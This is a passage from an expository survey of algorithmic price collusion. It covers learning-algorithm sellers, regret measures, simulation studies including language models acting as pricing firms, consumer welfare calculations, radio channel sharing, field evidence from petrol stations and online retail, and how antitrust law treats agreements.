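The optimiser earns even more by choosing a better distribution. With continuous prices, it should charge more than p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. A learner that charges any price p in this range then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average, so it gains nothing by cutting its price. If the optimiser charges prices near 1 slightly more often, the learner earns slightly more by charging close to 1 than by charging less. The table gives the results for 100 prices.

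| Optimiser's prices | Learner charges | Learner earns | Optimiser earns | Average price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniformly random** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| **Best fixed distribution** | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. The learner always profits too. If the optimiser earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 on average by charging c/2 throughout, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns at least that much in the long run. Similar results hold for logit demand if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

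The optimiser does not punish the learner, because it draws its prices from the same distribution whatever the learner does. However, it has high external regret. Against a learner that charges 0.98, a fixed price of 0.97 would have earned the optimiser 0.97 per round instead of 0.36. The optimiser does not fix its price at 0.97 because a learner that faced that price in every round would soon undercut it. Hartline calls this outcome non-competitive but not collusive, and adds that regulators would still have to deal with it.

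Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers in this market use mean-based no-regret rules. Their upper bound on how long this takes is of the order of k^(3k) · √(T log k) rounds, where k is the number of prices and T is the number of rounds in the game. With only 20 prices, the bound is shorter than the game only if the game lasts more than 10^150 rounds. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations of a linear market, however, mean-based rules came close to the Nash price within 250,000 rounds.

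### Swap regret

External regret compares a seller's record with one fixed price. *Swap regret*, which some papers call calibrated regret, compares it with every plan that replaces each price the seller charged with another. A plan might replace every 3 with 2.56 and every 21 with 18.2. If π(a) is the price that replaces a, swap regret is the largest value, over all such plans, of

(total payoff from π(a) in the rounds when the seller charged a, added up over all a) − (payoff the seller received),

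with the rivals' prices unchanged. A plan that replaces every price with the same one gives external regret, so swap regret is never smaller.

In the cycle of 3 and 21, the plan just mentioned raises the average payoff from 2.63 to 3.51. Each seller has a swap regret of 0.88 per round but no external regret. A seller with a no-swap-regret rule would therefore abandon the cycle.

When every seller's swap regret vanishes, their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over price combinations in which no seller that knows its own assigned price could gain by charging a different one. Bichler and colleagues cite proofs that, with all-or-nothing demand, the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium. Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers logit demand, because every no-swap-regret rule is domination-avoiding. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) also concludes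 that two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while charging prices above the competitive level, and bases an audit on this result.

Sellers can convert any no-external-regret rule into one with the stronger guarantee, no swap regret. Hartline describes a method for this that Blum and Mansour published in 2007. It runs a separate copy of the rule for each price, and each copy learns what the seller should have charged instead of that price.

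A no-swap-regret rule also limits an optimiser's long-run gain to what it could earn by playing its best fixed distribution over its options. An optimiser can sometimes earn more against an ordinary no-regret learner by changing its behaviour over time, for example by making an option attractive and then profiting while the learner is slow to give it up.

In the pricing game, however, that distribution already raises the average price to 0.73. The learner has no better response to it, and the optimiser has no better way to play against the learner. The two programs therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out. Requiring low swap regret rules out this outcome only if the requirement applies to both sellers. The optimiser would fail it, because its swap regret is at least as large as its external regret of 0.61 per round.

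In other games, a correlated equilibrium may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study correlated equilibria in which each player could earn just as much with one fixed action. They call these *information-value-free* because a player gains nothing from correlating its actions with the others'. Every Nash equilibrium is of this kind, and a computer with the full payoff table can find an information-value-free equilibrium quickly.

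Learners may never reach a Nash equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues consider a no-swap-regret rule playing against any of a broad class of rules that give up slightly worse options gradually instead of abruptly. They prove that for every such pair there are games in which the record of play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium, and therefore from every Nash equilibrium. They argue that the Nash price is a doubtful benchmark for judging algorithms in markets generally, even though learners do reach it in some standard pricing models.

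## Is it collusion, or a mistake in learning?

Two sellers may keep their prices high because each expects a price war if it cuts its price, or because neither has learned what a cut would earn. Buyers pay the same either way, but researchers disagree about whether the second case counts as collusion.

### The case for each definition

Economists who follow Harrington call high prices collusion only if they are supported by a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) give a practical argument for this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. If a rival would keep its price high whatever happened, a seller could earn more by undercutting it. The owner of a program that badly misses such opportunities would probably soon drop it. High prices supported by punishments are a more lasting problem, because the punishments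 can leave neither seller with a reason to change.

Calvano and colleagues distrust high prices as evidence of collusion partly because of earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008). Firms in those simulations learned to restrict their output, which raised prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and ignored future profits, although such firms could not have deterred each other from producing more.

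The opposing argument is that high prices harm buyers whatever sustains them. Banchio and Mantegazza found that learners can come to charge high prices together with little monitoring of each other, and conclude that regulation will have to adapt. Owners may also be slow to correct a profitable mistake. Two naive UCB sellers with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3 each earn 0.6 a round. If one firm switched to a program that undercuts its rival, it would earn 1 a round at first, but only 0.3 once the rival had also learned to price low.

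A seller can also keep prices up on its own. In Hartline's example, a learner faces a seller that never reacts, and only the unreactive seller's conduct is non-competitive. The choice of definition therefore also affects whether the blame falls on both sellers, one of them or neither.

### What memory adds

A context-free bandit keeps one estimate for each price, whatever happened in the previous round. A learner with memory can keep a separate estimate for each price in each situation, such as "both priced high last time". With two prices and a memory of one round, there are four situations, and a strategy specifies a price for each.

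| Strategy | Both were high | Only the rival was low | Only this seller was low | Both were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | High | Low | High | Low |
| **Grim trigger** | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | High | Low | Low | High |
| **Win-shift, lose-shift** | Low | Low | Low | High |

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the same two Q-learners played each other throughout training, they adopted every strategy in the table except grim trigger, which they hardly ever used. People often use grim trigger and rarely use win-stay, lose-shift. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight.

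Suppose two sellers use win-stay, lose-shift, and each earns β = 0.8 per round when both price high and γ = 0.4 when both price low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1 that round. Both then price low for a round and earn 0.4 each before returning to the high price. The undercutter earns 1.4 over the two rounds, compared with 1.6 if it had kept its price high. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the same response doesn't deter undercutting, because the undercutter earns 1.3 instead of 1.2.

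A context-free bandit cannot follow any of these strategies. If a rival undercuts it, its average profit at the high price falls, and it may eventually change its price. But it does not distinguish a rival's price cut from any other cause of low profits.

### Calvano and colleagues' experiment

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers in a logit market where customers can decide not to buy. Each unit costs 1 to make, the Nash price is about 1.47, and the jointly optimal price is about 1.93. The sellers choose among 15 prices covering slightly more than this range, and each remembers both prices from the previous round. Each seller can therefore face 225 situations and needs an estimate for every price in each one, or 3,375 estimates in all.

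After each round, a seller updates the estimate for the price it charged in the situation it was in:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α determines how fast old information fades, and δ is the weight on future profits, normally 0.95. Sellers start by choosing prices almost entirely at random and gradually stop experimenting. A simulation ends when neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically takes 400,000 to several million rounds.

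Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. Average profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the joint optimum, and 85 per cent in the case they examined most closely. Two sellers would earn that much if both charged about 1.77, which is only two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the jointly optimal price.

In about half of those simulations, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's. On average, a seller could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching to its best response. But the strategies were very rarely optimal in every situation the sellers might have faced, so most of the threats were not fully credible.

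To find out what kept prices up, the researchers made one seller cut its price and then let both programs carry on. The rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Even a short punishment like this can make undercutting unprofitable. When both sellers charge 1.77, each earns 0.321 a round. A seller that undercuts does best at about 1.60, earning 0.351 in that round. If both then charge 1.60 for one round, each earns 0.272, and that loss of 0.049 outweighs the gain of 0.030.

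If the threat of punishment sustains high prices, sellers that give less weight to future profit should charge less. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit measure fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. It rose slightly when they lowered δ further, which deterrence cannot explain. They suggest that δ also changes how quickly the programs learn. Some of the extra profit at low δ therefore probably comes from imperfect learning.

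### Is poor exploration to blame?

Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that these outcomes only look collusive and are caused by too little exploration. Bichler and colleagues describe a later study by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that explored enough showed no collusion. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Abada and colleagues also found that more advanced programs outperform Q-learning without colluding.

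The same paper cites an objection by Epivent and Lambin (2024) to the forced price cut. They found that the programs also respond to a price rise with a "punishment", even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. A price drop after a forced cut may therefore be the program's usual reaction to any disturbance.

In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and his co-authors contrast programs that explore at random with those that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed in 2021, which explore mechanically. They argue that the programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. More exploration reveals the profit from undercutting, as Abada and Lambin's explanation requires, but it also makes punishments harder to learn, because a seller cannot deter a rival that is choosing prices at random. Both explanations therefore predict less collusion when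 sellers explore more, so finding this result does not show which is correct.

### Faster learners

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran the same market with a more modern method, soft actor-critic. This method uses neural networks, so what a seller learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. The sellers needed about 50,000 rounds, which would still take nearly six years if they changed prices once an hour.

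At the end of each of 100 simulations, Frick switched off learning and random exploration. He then forced one seller to charge its best one-round price against its rival, and repeated the test for the other seller. In 36 per cent of the tests, the price cut was unprofitable. In those cases, the rival cut its own price for about one round, and both sellers then raised their prices again in small matching steps. When Frick repeated the forced cut for five rounds, 83 per cent of these cuts remained unprofitable.

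The 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it seems. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash price, the figure was already 41 per cent. Undercutting gains almost nothing near the Nash price, so even a small reaction can make it unprofitable. The test is informative only when prices are well above the Nash price.

Frick also reports that the profitable cuts typically gained hundredths of a per cent, but this is the gain averaged over 100 rounds. The sellers' profits were on average 30 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the joint optimum. At the price that gives this profit, the best undercut earns about 0.9 per cent extra in one round, or 0.009 per cent averaged over 100, even if the rival never responds. These small gains are therefore not evidence that punishment nearly made the cuts unprofitable.

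Sellers using a different learning method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profits more than 80 per cent of the way to the joint optimum in about 5,000 rounds. They priced high unconditionally, without punishments. The definition based on conduct would therefore exclude the sellers that harmed buyers most in this comparison.

### Would firms choose such programs?

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) test the argument that owners would drop programs that others can exploit. They trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs and sorted them by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent designed to exploit it. Each firm then chose one of ten combinations of program type and learning speed. Its program played 10,000 rounds against one it had not trained with, which would take about three months if prices changed every 15 minutes.

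Collusion persisted when sellers could choose their programs and both had a unit cost of 1. Profits were about 70 per cent of the way to the joint optimum in one equilibrium and about 50 per cent in another, where firms chose randomly among three combinations. When one seller's cost was 0.8, collusion did not persist, because that seller did better with a competitive program. Calvano and colleagues had found 76 per cent on the same measure with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers had identical learning settings and could not choose their programs.

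Luo and colleagues also tested a version of UCB that keeps separate records for each combination of last round's prices. These programs colluded more with each other than the Q-learners did, but they were easier to exploit. A Q-learner with random starting estimates was a best response to most of them. This supports Calvano and colleagues' argument that firms would abandon such programs, provided that firms consider programs other than UCB. All these equilibria were found among the programs the researchers offered, and a program outside that list might undermine them.

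Firms may even prefer a program that learns slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies context-free learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma that always end at the low price. Each firm chooses only how fast its program adjusts. A faster program starts undercutting sooner, but if β + γ is greater than 1, it also makes the rival cut its price sooner. Under some further conditions, both firms then choose moderate speeds in equilibrium, which prolongs the period of high prices. The two-price market described earlier meets the first condition, with β = 8/11 and γ = 5/11.

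### Does timing matter?

In most of these simulations, both sellers update their prices at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* varies how often this happens, using Q-learners with three kinds of information.

| What the seller responds to | Always update together | Never update together |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (context-free)** | High prices if exploration is low | Little or no collusion |
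| **Rival's average price since its own last update** | High prices | Barely more collusion than between untrained programs |
| **Rival's current price** | High prices | High prices |

Context-free sellers need to move together because of the cycle that Banchio and Mantegazza described. After a spell of low prices, both sellers come to rank the high price first and raise their prices in the same round. If only one can move, it earns little at the high price and goes back to the low one. In one demonstration with two prices, the sellers updated together for the first 100,000 updates and cooperated for much of that time. Once the updates became independent, the sellers stopped returning to the high price together and ended up pricing low most of the time.

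The paper concludes that collusion between context-free sellers is unlikely in ordinary retail markets, where stock levels and customer visits trigger price changes at different times. It is more plausible in repeated auctions, where everyone bids at once. The experiments did not include UCB, though, and sellers might buy software that updates on the same schedule.

### Language models as sellers

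Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put language models in charge of four competing firms. The market has the same demand and costs as Calvano and colleagues' but twice as many sellers, so the Nash price is 1.33 and the jointly optimal price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each. The models could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. The table gives the results when all four firms used the same model. The profit measure is 0 at the Nash level and 100 at the joint optimum.

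| Model | Profit measure | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek Flash** | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The GPT firms earned low profits because they usually charged too much, not because they competed. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, the price Gemini always opened with.

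In mixed markets, the models that kept prices up did not earn the most. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, but the profit measure was 59 for Gemini and 87 for DeepSeek. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms had the highest average profit measure, 92, while markets with one firm from each of the four models averaged 2.

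Undercutting was profitable partly because rivals seldom responded by cutting their own prices. After round 30, Gemini firms that a rival had newly undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms did so 18 per cent of the time. These models kept prices close to the joint optimum with little sign of the punishments that Harrington's definition of collusion requires.

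Like a bandit learner, each model chose prices repeatedly, saw its own profit and did not know the demand curve. But it also saw all four firms' prices for the last 20 rounds, kept short notes between rounds, and knew its costs and the number of firms. It could also draw on its training, and many of the notes mentioned price wars or cooperation. These sellers therefore resemble learners with memory more than context-free bandits. Stronger models might behave differently.

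### Forcing a price cut

In a simulation, researchers can separate the explanations as follows.

1. Let the sellers settle on prices above the Nash level, then switch off learning and random exploration.
2. Force one seller to charge its best one-round price against its rival, then let both programs carry on.
3. Compare its total profit over the following rounds with its profit in an identical run without the cut.
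4. Check whether the rival cut its price, and whether it would also have done so after a price rise.
5. Repeat the test with the other seller.

| | Rival cuts its price | Rival does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Undercutting does not pay** | Punishment deters undercutting | The seller was already charging its best price |
| **Undercutting pays** | The punishment is too weak | The seller missed a profitable price cut |

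Hartline's learner would fall in the top right cell, since it already charges the best-response price. The high prices in that case come from the other seller.

Two identical UCB sellers fall in the bottom right. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, both rank the high price first, and with learning switched off they would charge it forever. If one seller is forced to undercut, it earns 1 instead of 0.6, and its rival does not respond. By Harrington's definition they are not colluding, although buyers pay the high price in nearly every round.

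The sellers' arrangement is fragile if they keep learning. In the earlier example with a bonus of 1/√n, each seller has priced low only 10 times in the first 1,000 rounds, always together with the other. Suppose one is forced to price low alone in round 1,001. It earns 1 for the first time, which raises its average for the low price from 0.30 to 0.36. With the bonus added, this is high enough that the seller undercuts again in the next round and continues for at least 1,000 rounds.

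The rival first tries the low price 26 rounds after the forced cut, then immediately returns to the high one. Over the 1,000 rounds starting with the forced cut, the undercutter earns about 830 instead of 600, while the rival earns only about 70. The rival eventually charges the low price more often, but it changes far too slowly to deter undercutting.

The result changes if the UCB seller's rival copies its price within the same round, as in one of the simulations by Hansen and colleagues. A UCB seller forced to price low then earns 0.3 instead of 0.6, so it does not gain by undercutting. A copier forced to undercut still earns 1, because the UCB seller does not respond.

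## Who gains and who loses?

Learners that reach the joint optimum earn the highest possible total payoff, whether they share radio channels or sell in a market. On radio channels, the learners are the users, so a higher total means that more messages get through. In a market, the total includes the sellers' profits but not the losses of the buyers who pay for them.

### What buyers lose

In the two-seller market described earlier, with demand figures from Wu and Zeevi, each seller has no costs and sells 2.5 − 0.6p units when both charge p. If both move from the Nash price of 1.5625 to the joint optimum of 2.083, the price rises by a third and each seller's sales fall by a fifth, from 1.5625 to 1.25 units.

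Economists measure what buyers get out of a market by *consumer surplus*, the most they would have been willing to pay for their purchases minus what they actually paid. A small price rise costs buyers that amount on every unit they are still buying. Since sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, the buyers' total loss is the price rise multiplied by average sales along the way:

2 sellers × 0.521 × (1.5625 + 1.25)/2 = 1.46.

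Most of this is a transfer. Buyers still buy 2.5 units in total and pay 0.521 more for each, so 1.30 moves from them to the sellers. Buyers also stop buying 0.625 units, so the sellers lose the 0.98 they used to earn on those units. Buyers lose another 0.16 because they valued those units at slightly more than the old price.

| | Units still sold | Units no longer sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
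| **Sellers** | +1.30 | −0.98 | +0.33 |
| **Buyers** | −1.30 | −0.16 | −1.46 |
| **Everyone** | 0 | −1.14 | −1.14 |

Buyers lose 4.50 for every 1.00 the sellers gain. The loss of 1.14, which benefits nobody, is the value of goods that people wanted and the sellers could have supplied at no cost. This calculation gives money the same weight whoever receives it, even if buyers are poorer than sellers. Some totals differ by 0.01 because of rounding.

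Even the Nash price is too high to maximize total welfare. The two products differ, so each seller can charge more than its cost without losing all its customers. With no costs, total welfare would be highest, at 10.42, if the price were zero.

Researchers usually report how much of the possible extra profit the sellers captured, which can be a poor guide to the harm.

| Price both charge | Surplus-capture ratio | Sellers' revenue | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
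|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5625 (Nash)** | 0 | 4.88 | 4.07 | 8.95 |
| **1.667** | 0.36 | 5.00 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| **1.80** | 0.70 | 5.11 | 3.36 | 8.47 |
| **2.083 (joint optimum)** | 1 | 5.21 | 2.60 | 7.81 |
| **2.50** | 0.36 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 6.67 |

The sellers earn the same at a price of 1.667 as at 2.50, but compared with the Nash price, buyers lose 0.32 at the lower price and 2.40 at the higher one. Near the joint optimum, raising the price further adds little to the sellers' earnings but still hurts buyers a lot. For example, raising it from 1.80 to 2.083 earns the sellers another 0.10 and costs buyers 0.76. Prices can also be so high that everyone loses, as with the four GPT firms in Lee's simulations.

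### What radios gain by coordinating

Radios gain far more from coordination, relative to what they would get without it. Suppose two radios share channels with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and both know these means but have no way to agree on who takes which channel.

If each device maximizes its own reward and both use the same strategy, they end up choosing the 0.9 channel 60 per cent of the time and the 0.6 channel 40 per cent of the time. A device then averages 0.36 on either channel, because the other device leaves the first channel free 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The third channel would yield only 0.3, so neither device can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the devices collide in 52 per cent of rounds.

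They would do slightly better by spreading out more. If they all choose independently at random with the same probabilities, they do best by playing the three channels about 41, 36 and 23 per cent of the time.

| How the devices choose | Average total per round |
|---|---|
| Both always play the best channel | 0 |
| Both choose at random, each for its own benefit | 0.72 |
| Both choose at random, for their joint benefit | 0.82 |
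| They divide the two best channels | 1.50 |

The devices lose 0.10 a round here by acting selfishly and another 0.68 by failing to coordinate. Dividing the channels more than doubles what selfish devices get, whereas moving to the joint optimum raises the sellers' revenue by less than 7 per cent. The devices' gain also comes at no one else's expense, because it consists of messages that would otherwise have been lost in collisions.

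Some selfish behaviour in the channel game only moves rewards between players. A device that keeps the 0.9 channel to itself gains at the other device's expense, but their total reward is still 1.5. Where players can share an arm, selfish choices lower the total, though the price of anarchy in the model described earlier is always below 2.

The players' joint optimum is best for society only if it affects nobody else. In licensed bands, it may affect the licence holder. Boursier and Perchet mention the "hidden node problem", in which a device fails to detect the licence holder's transmission and so transmits over it. If the players' rewards leave out that damage, the licence holder can lose from their cooperation, as buyers do when sellers collude.

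### The trial in Rennes

The trial mentioned at the start, in which a device used UCB to choose among three channels, took place in an unlicensed band, where no user has priority. *IoTligent* (Moy, 2019) gives the detailed results. The device sent a message every two hours for 11 days and counted an attempt as successful if it received an acknowledgement.

| Channel | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
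|---|---|---|---|
| **868.1 MHz** | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| **868.3 MHz** | 61 | 7 | 11.5% |
| **868.5 MHz** | 39 | 2 | 5.1% |
| **Total** | 129 | 9 | 7.0% |

A device that used the three channels equally often would succeed in about 5.5 per cent of attempts, the average of the three rates, or about seven times in 129 attempts. The learning device succeeded nine times. Using only the best channel would have produced about 15 successes on average.

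According to Moy's figures, the doubled transmission rate that Boursier and Perchet report is a projection of what UCB would achieve in the long run, once it had nearly stopped exploring. The projection is uncertain because seven successes in 61 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 6 and 22 per cent.

If the projection is right, the device can deliver the same number of messages with half as many transmissions. According to Moy, this would double its battery life. It would also free up the band for others, so outsiders would gain from the device's success, unlike buyers in a market.

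The trial had only one learning device, so it did not test whether several learners can divide channels among themselves. Moy, Besson and colleagues went on to test such devices under heavy artificial traffic in a shielded chamber, and *Decentralized spectrum learning for radio collision mitigation in ultra-dense IoT networks* (2020) reports that the devices coped. Sharing licensed bands is further off, and Boursier and Perchet call it a "futuristic application".

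### Petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change in real time to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The best-known field study of such software, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each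 other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for example because a new manager both bought software and changed the station's pricing. To deal with this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt based on the share of its brand's stations that had. They reasoned that head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, and that these decisions do not depend on any one station's circumstances. The method could still mislead if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing policy at the same time.

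| Stations | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | About 15% higher |
| Areas with two or three stations, all of which adopted | Almost 40% higher |
| Areas with two or three stations, only some of which adopted | No increase |
| Areas with only one station | No increase |

The software did not help stations with no local rivals (last row). It should have helped them too if it merely predicted demand better, so the increase elsewhere probably came from weaker competition.

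Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) give more detail in a draft that covers 2016 to 2018 and uses a slightly different test for adoption. In areas with two stations that both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent. Prices rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of 50 litres. (The figure of 28 per cent that Bichler and colleagues quote comes from an even earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020).)

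The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. By then, each station was more likely to respond to the other's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting does not pay.

This pattern fits collusion supported by punishment better than naive collusion, because a context-free bandit that never sees its rival's price cannot match a cut immediately. However, stations can also match prices without learning software. Shell introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software spread.

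A newer study from Brazil had better information about who used the software. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes the study in an account of the competition authority's investigation of Aprix, whose software recommends a daily price to each petrol station. It bases the price on the station's own records and rivals' public prices, and the manager decides whether to accept it.

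The authority's economists compared weekly prices at Aprix's clients with those at other stations in the same municipalities from 2015 to 2022. They knew which stations were clients but not when each joined, so they used early 2020, when the company was growing fast, as the starting date for all.

After that date, petrol prices at client stations rose by 0.02 to 0.03 reais a litre more than at other stations, or 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. The estimates for ethanol and diesel were also around 1 per cent or less, and there was no consistent effect for natural gas. The economists called the effect small and warned that it did not prove the software was the cause.

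The Brazilian increase looks much smaller than the one of almost 40 per cent partly because it is a percentage of the whole retail price, not of the much smaller margin. The Brazilian study also averages over all clients, whether or not their rivals used the software. The German draft's comparable average was a price increase of 0.6 euro cents a litre, and the Brazilian increase for petrol was about 0.4 to 0.6 US cents. If other stations in a municipality raised their prices in response to the clients' increases, the true effect in Brazil was larger than the estimate.

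### Online sellers

Bichler and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that pricing software was already helping to set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon by 2015. The estimate does not measure whether the software raised prices.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* tracks online sellers' prices before and after they start using repricing tools. Buyers gained at first, because sellers that adopted a tool cut their prices by 17 per cent and market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent.

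The companies that make these tools then developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price wars. A seller using one regularly raises its price in the hope that rivals will follow, and they often do. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after a seller adopted such a strategy.

If both effects occurred in full in the same market, they would nearly cancel out, leaving prices less than 1 per cent above where they started. But the averages come from different groups of markets, so they do not show that buyers overall neither gain nor lose. Price cycles of this kind were still rare in the data. Musolff's model suggests that they could spread if the available tools stayed the same, and that the average price over a cycle would then be the monopoly price.

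Resetting is a way of signalling through prices, much as some radio algorithms signal through collisions. The seller loses some sales by raising its price first, but gains if its rivals respond. Unlike naive collusion, resetting requires at least one seller, or the maker of its software, to have planned for how rivals would react.

Prices can also rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others, according to research by Brown and MacKay (2023) cited by Lee. A slower seller has little reason to undercut a rival that can match its new price almost immediately. The sellers don't have to learn anything or agree on prices for this to happen.

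*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes how buyers could gain from coordination between sellers. Its simulated sellers learn what price to charge and how much to bid for advertising. When customers find it difficult to search for alternatives, the sellers can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers their costs and leads them to charge less than the competitive price. Sellers and buyers both gain. The platform earns less from advertising, but the paper finds that it can still benefit because lower prices increase sales.

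The paper also uses Amazon data on more than 2,000 search terms and 2 million products. It infers the use of algorithms from how closely prices move together. Consistent with the model, it finds that where search is costly, more use of algorithms is associated with relatively lower prices. Since correlated prices can have other causes, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same sellers before and after they adopt an algorithm.

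### Which programs set these prices?

None of these field studies shows that bandit learners caused the price increases. In Germany, the researchers could not observe the software. They inferred that a station had changed how it set prices, but could not tell whether its new program learned from experience, followed fixed rules, or combined the two.

They also did not know whether competing stations bought their software from the same company. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If local rivals shared that supplier, their prices might have risen because it used a common pricing rule or pooled their data, not because independent programs had learned to cooperate. US lawsuits over rental software raise a similar issue.

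For online sellers, fixed rules are the more likely explanation. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that these rules are far more common in online retail than learning algorithms. A typical rule might keep a price slightly below the cheapest rival's unless the profit margin gets too small. Musolff's resetting strategies are rules of this kind.

Learning programs are also on sale. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) examines 185 repricing tools from 130 companies. Some of the tools cost only a few dozen euros a month. Some suppliers say that their tools experiment with prices, estimate demand or learn rivals' strategies. But Calzolari and Hanspach had to rely mainly on the suppliers' descriptions because they could not inspect the programs. They also left out software that large firms write for themselves.

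Price patterns alone may not be enough to identify naive collusion. Calzolari and Hanspach cite studies of online pharmacies and the Dutch marketplace Bol.com that found that simple rules can produce the pricing patterns typical of algorithms. Researchers would need to know what data each program used and when it experimented with prices. They could then check whether sellers' experiments coincided often enough to hide that undercutting was profitable.

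Data on costs and demand would also help. A rise in margins shows that prices moved away from their earlier level, but not how far they are from the Nash price. Researchers also can't calculate the full loss to buyers from prices alone. In the two-seller example, they need both the price increase and the fall in sales.

The outcome also depends on whether people choose to use a program and follow its advice. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tests this in a laboratory market. In one version, participants could adopt an algorithm that recommended prices and override it at any time. In the other, adopting it meant handing over all pricing decisions until the end of that repeated game. Many participants adopted the algorithm, but there was only limited evidence that it led to collusion. Participants often overrode its recommendations or undercut its prices, which made others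 less willing to adopt it.

In October 2026, Lee called the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", while Wu and Zeevi called the empirical evidence on algorithmic collusion "sparse". Their assessments differ partly because they address different questions. Several studies link pricing software to higher prices in particular markets, but none traces those prices to independent programs that learned from their own profits.

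## Can an authority detect it or forbid it?

When two identical UCB sellers keep charging the high price, they harm buyers as much as a cartel charging the same price would. But an authority normally has to prove that a cartel's members agreed before it can punish them, and these sellers made no agreement.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes how the courts have narrowed the law's reach. In 1939 and 1946, the Supreme Court found that firms had colluded illegally without evidence of an explicit agreement. By 1993, the Court was describing tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". On the current view, which some lawyers dispute, liability requires an express agreement.

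European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, even without an agreement. The law still allows a firm to adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. Two bandit programs with no representation of a rival do not knowingly cooperate, and neither do owners who chose them independently.

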